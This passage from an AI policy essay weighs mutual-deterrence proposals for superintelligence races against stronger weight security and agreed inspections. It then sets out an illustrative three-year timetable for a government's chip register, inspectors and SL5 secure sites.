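A state that attacked after every alarm would be responding to a false alarm about two-thirds of the time. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, that share would fall to about 17%.

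Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They add that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can deter. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. These are fair points, but a vague threat deters less if the threatened side doesn't know what its rival can see. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart's institute, also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

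This deterrence doesn't depend on states being able to steal each other's weights. Inspectors could count a rival's chips, check how many are doing AI research and interview its staff while the weights stay secure. Full SL5 protection would still make quiet cyber sabotage harder. Large data centres would remain exposed to physical attack, but a state that could only bomb them would have fewer ways to send a warning first.

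This is a good reason to combine SL5 with agreed inspections, but it doesn't justify delaying security now. Nobody expects SL5 before 2028, and the protections companies can add sooner mainly keep out the rogue actors whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted to stop. Agreed visibility can start small. For example, Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

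Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to prevent conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Strong weight security fits both approaches better than it fits MAIM, because neither depends on keeping projects vulnerable. But mutual restraint requires each side to know whether the other is complying.

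### A three-year timetable for one government

Suppose a government has 100 specialists and starts work on all three measures in January 2027. The table shows one way to use the specialists. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews would take less than a year to set up, tamper-proof enclosures for existing chips one to three years, and new chips with stronger security two to five years. The staff numbers and most of the other dates are illustrative.

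| Work | Starts | First useful result | Complete | Specialists in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ready in months** | | | | |
| Reports on large clusters, training runs and incidents | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 12 | 30, 15, 10 |
| Whistleblower channels and staff interviews | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 10, 5, 5 |
| **A year or two** | | | | |
| Chip register and location checks | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 25, 20, 15 |
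| Evaluators and security inspectors with a legal right of access | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 20, 40, 35 |
| **Long lead times** | | | | |
| Tamper-proof enclosures for existing chips | Month 1 | Month 24 | Month 36 | 5, 10, 15 |
| Secure sites and new chips for SL5 | Month 1 | Month 24 | After month 36 | 10, 10, 20 |

At first, an agency should request only basic information, such as the address and computing power of each large cluster and the dates of planned training runs. It should ask for test results and detailed security plans only once it can protect them, so securing its own files is one of its first jobs.

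In the second year, most of the work moves from collecting reports to checking them. Evaluators with voluntary access can start early, but the government needs time to pass a law and to train and vet more people. The first inspections could test whether companies have reached SL3. The chip register would help inspectors choose sites, and evaluators could report any large cluster missing from it.

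The SL5 project starts in the first month and finishes last, but it uses only 40 of the 300 specialist-years. Evaluators and inspectors start three months later and account for 95. If the government waited a year before starting on SL5, it would free ten specialists for that year and delay the result by about a year. By month 24 the government could have a small pilot site, like the government prototype that IFP recommends.

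Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that governments should write rules first, then enforce them, then verify that companies comply. It makes sense for the parts to take effect in that order, since inspectors can't identify a violation until someone has defined it. But verification hardware takes so long to develop that engineers need to begin before legislators have settled the rules. Engineers can reduce the risk of building the wrong thing by starting with functions that many rules would need, such as proving where a chip is and which program it is running.

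In the United States, this plan would also have to continue under a new president, who will take office in January 2029, month 25 of the plan. By then the reports and inspections should be running, but the hardware projects will have produced only early results. A new president can easily end duties that rest on a predecessor's order, as happened with the 2023 executive order. Congress would therefore need to authorise and fund the longest projects before 2029, even though they will have few results by then to justify the spending.
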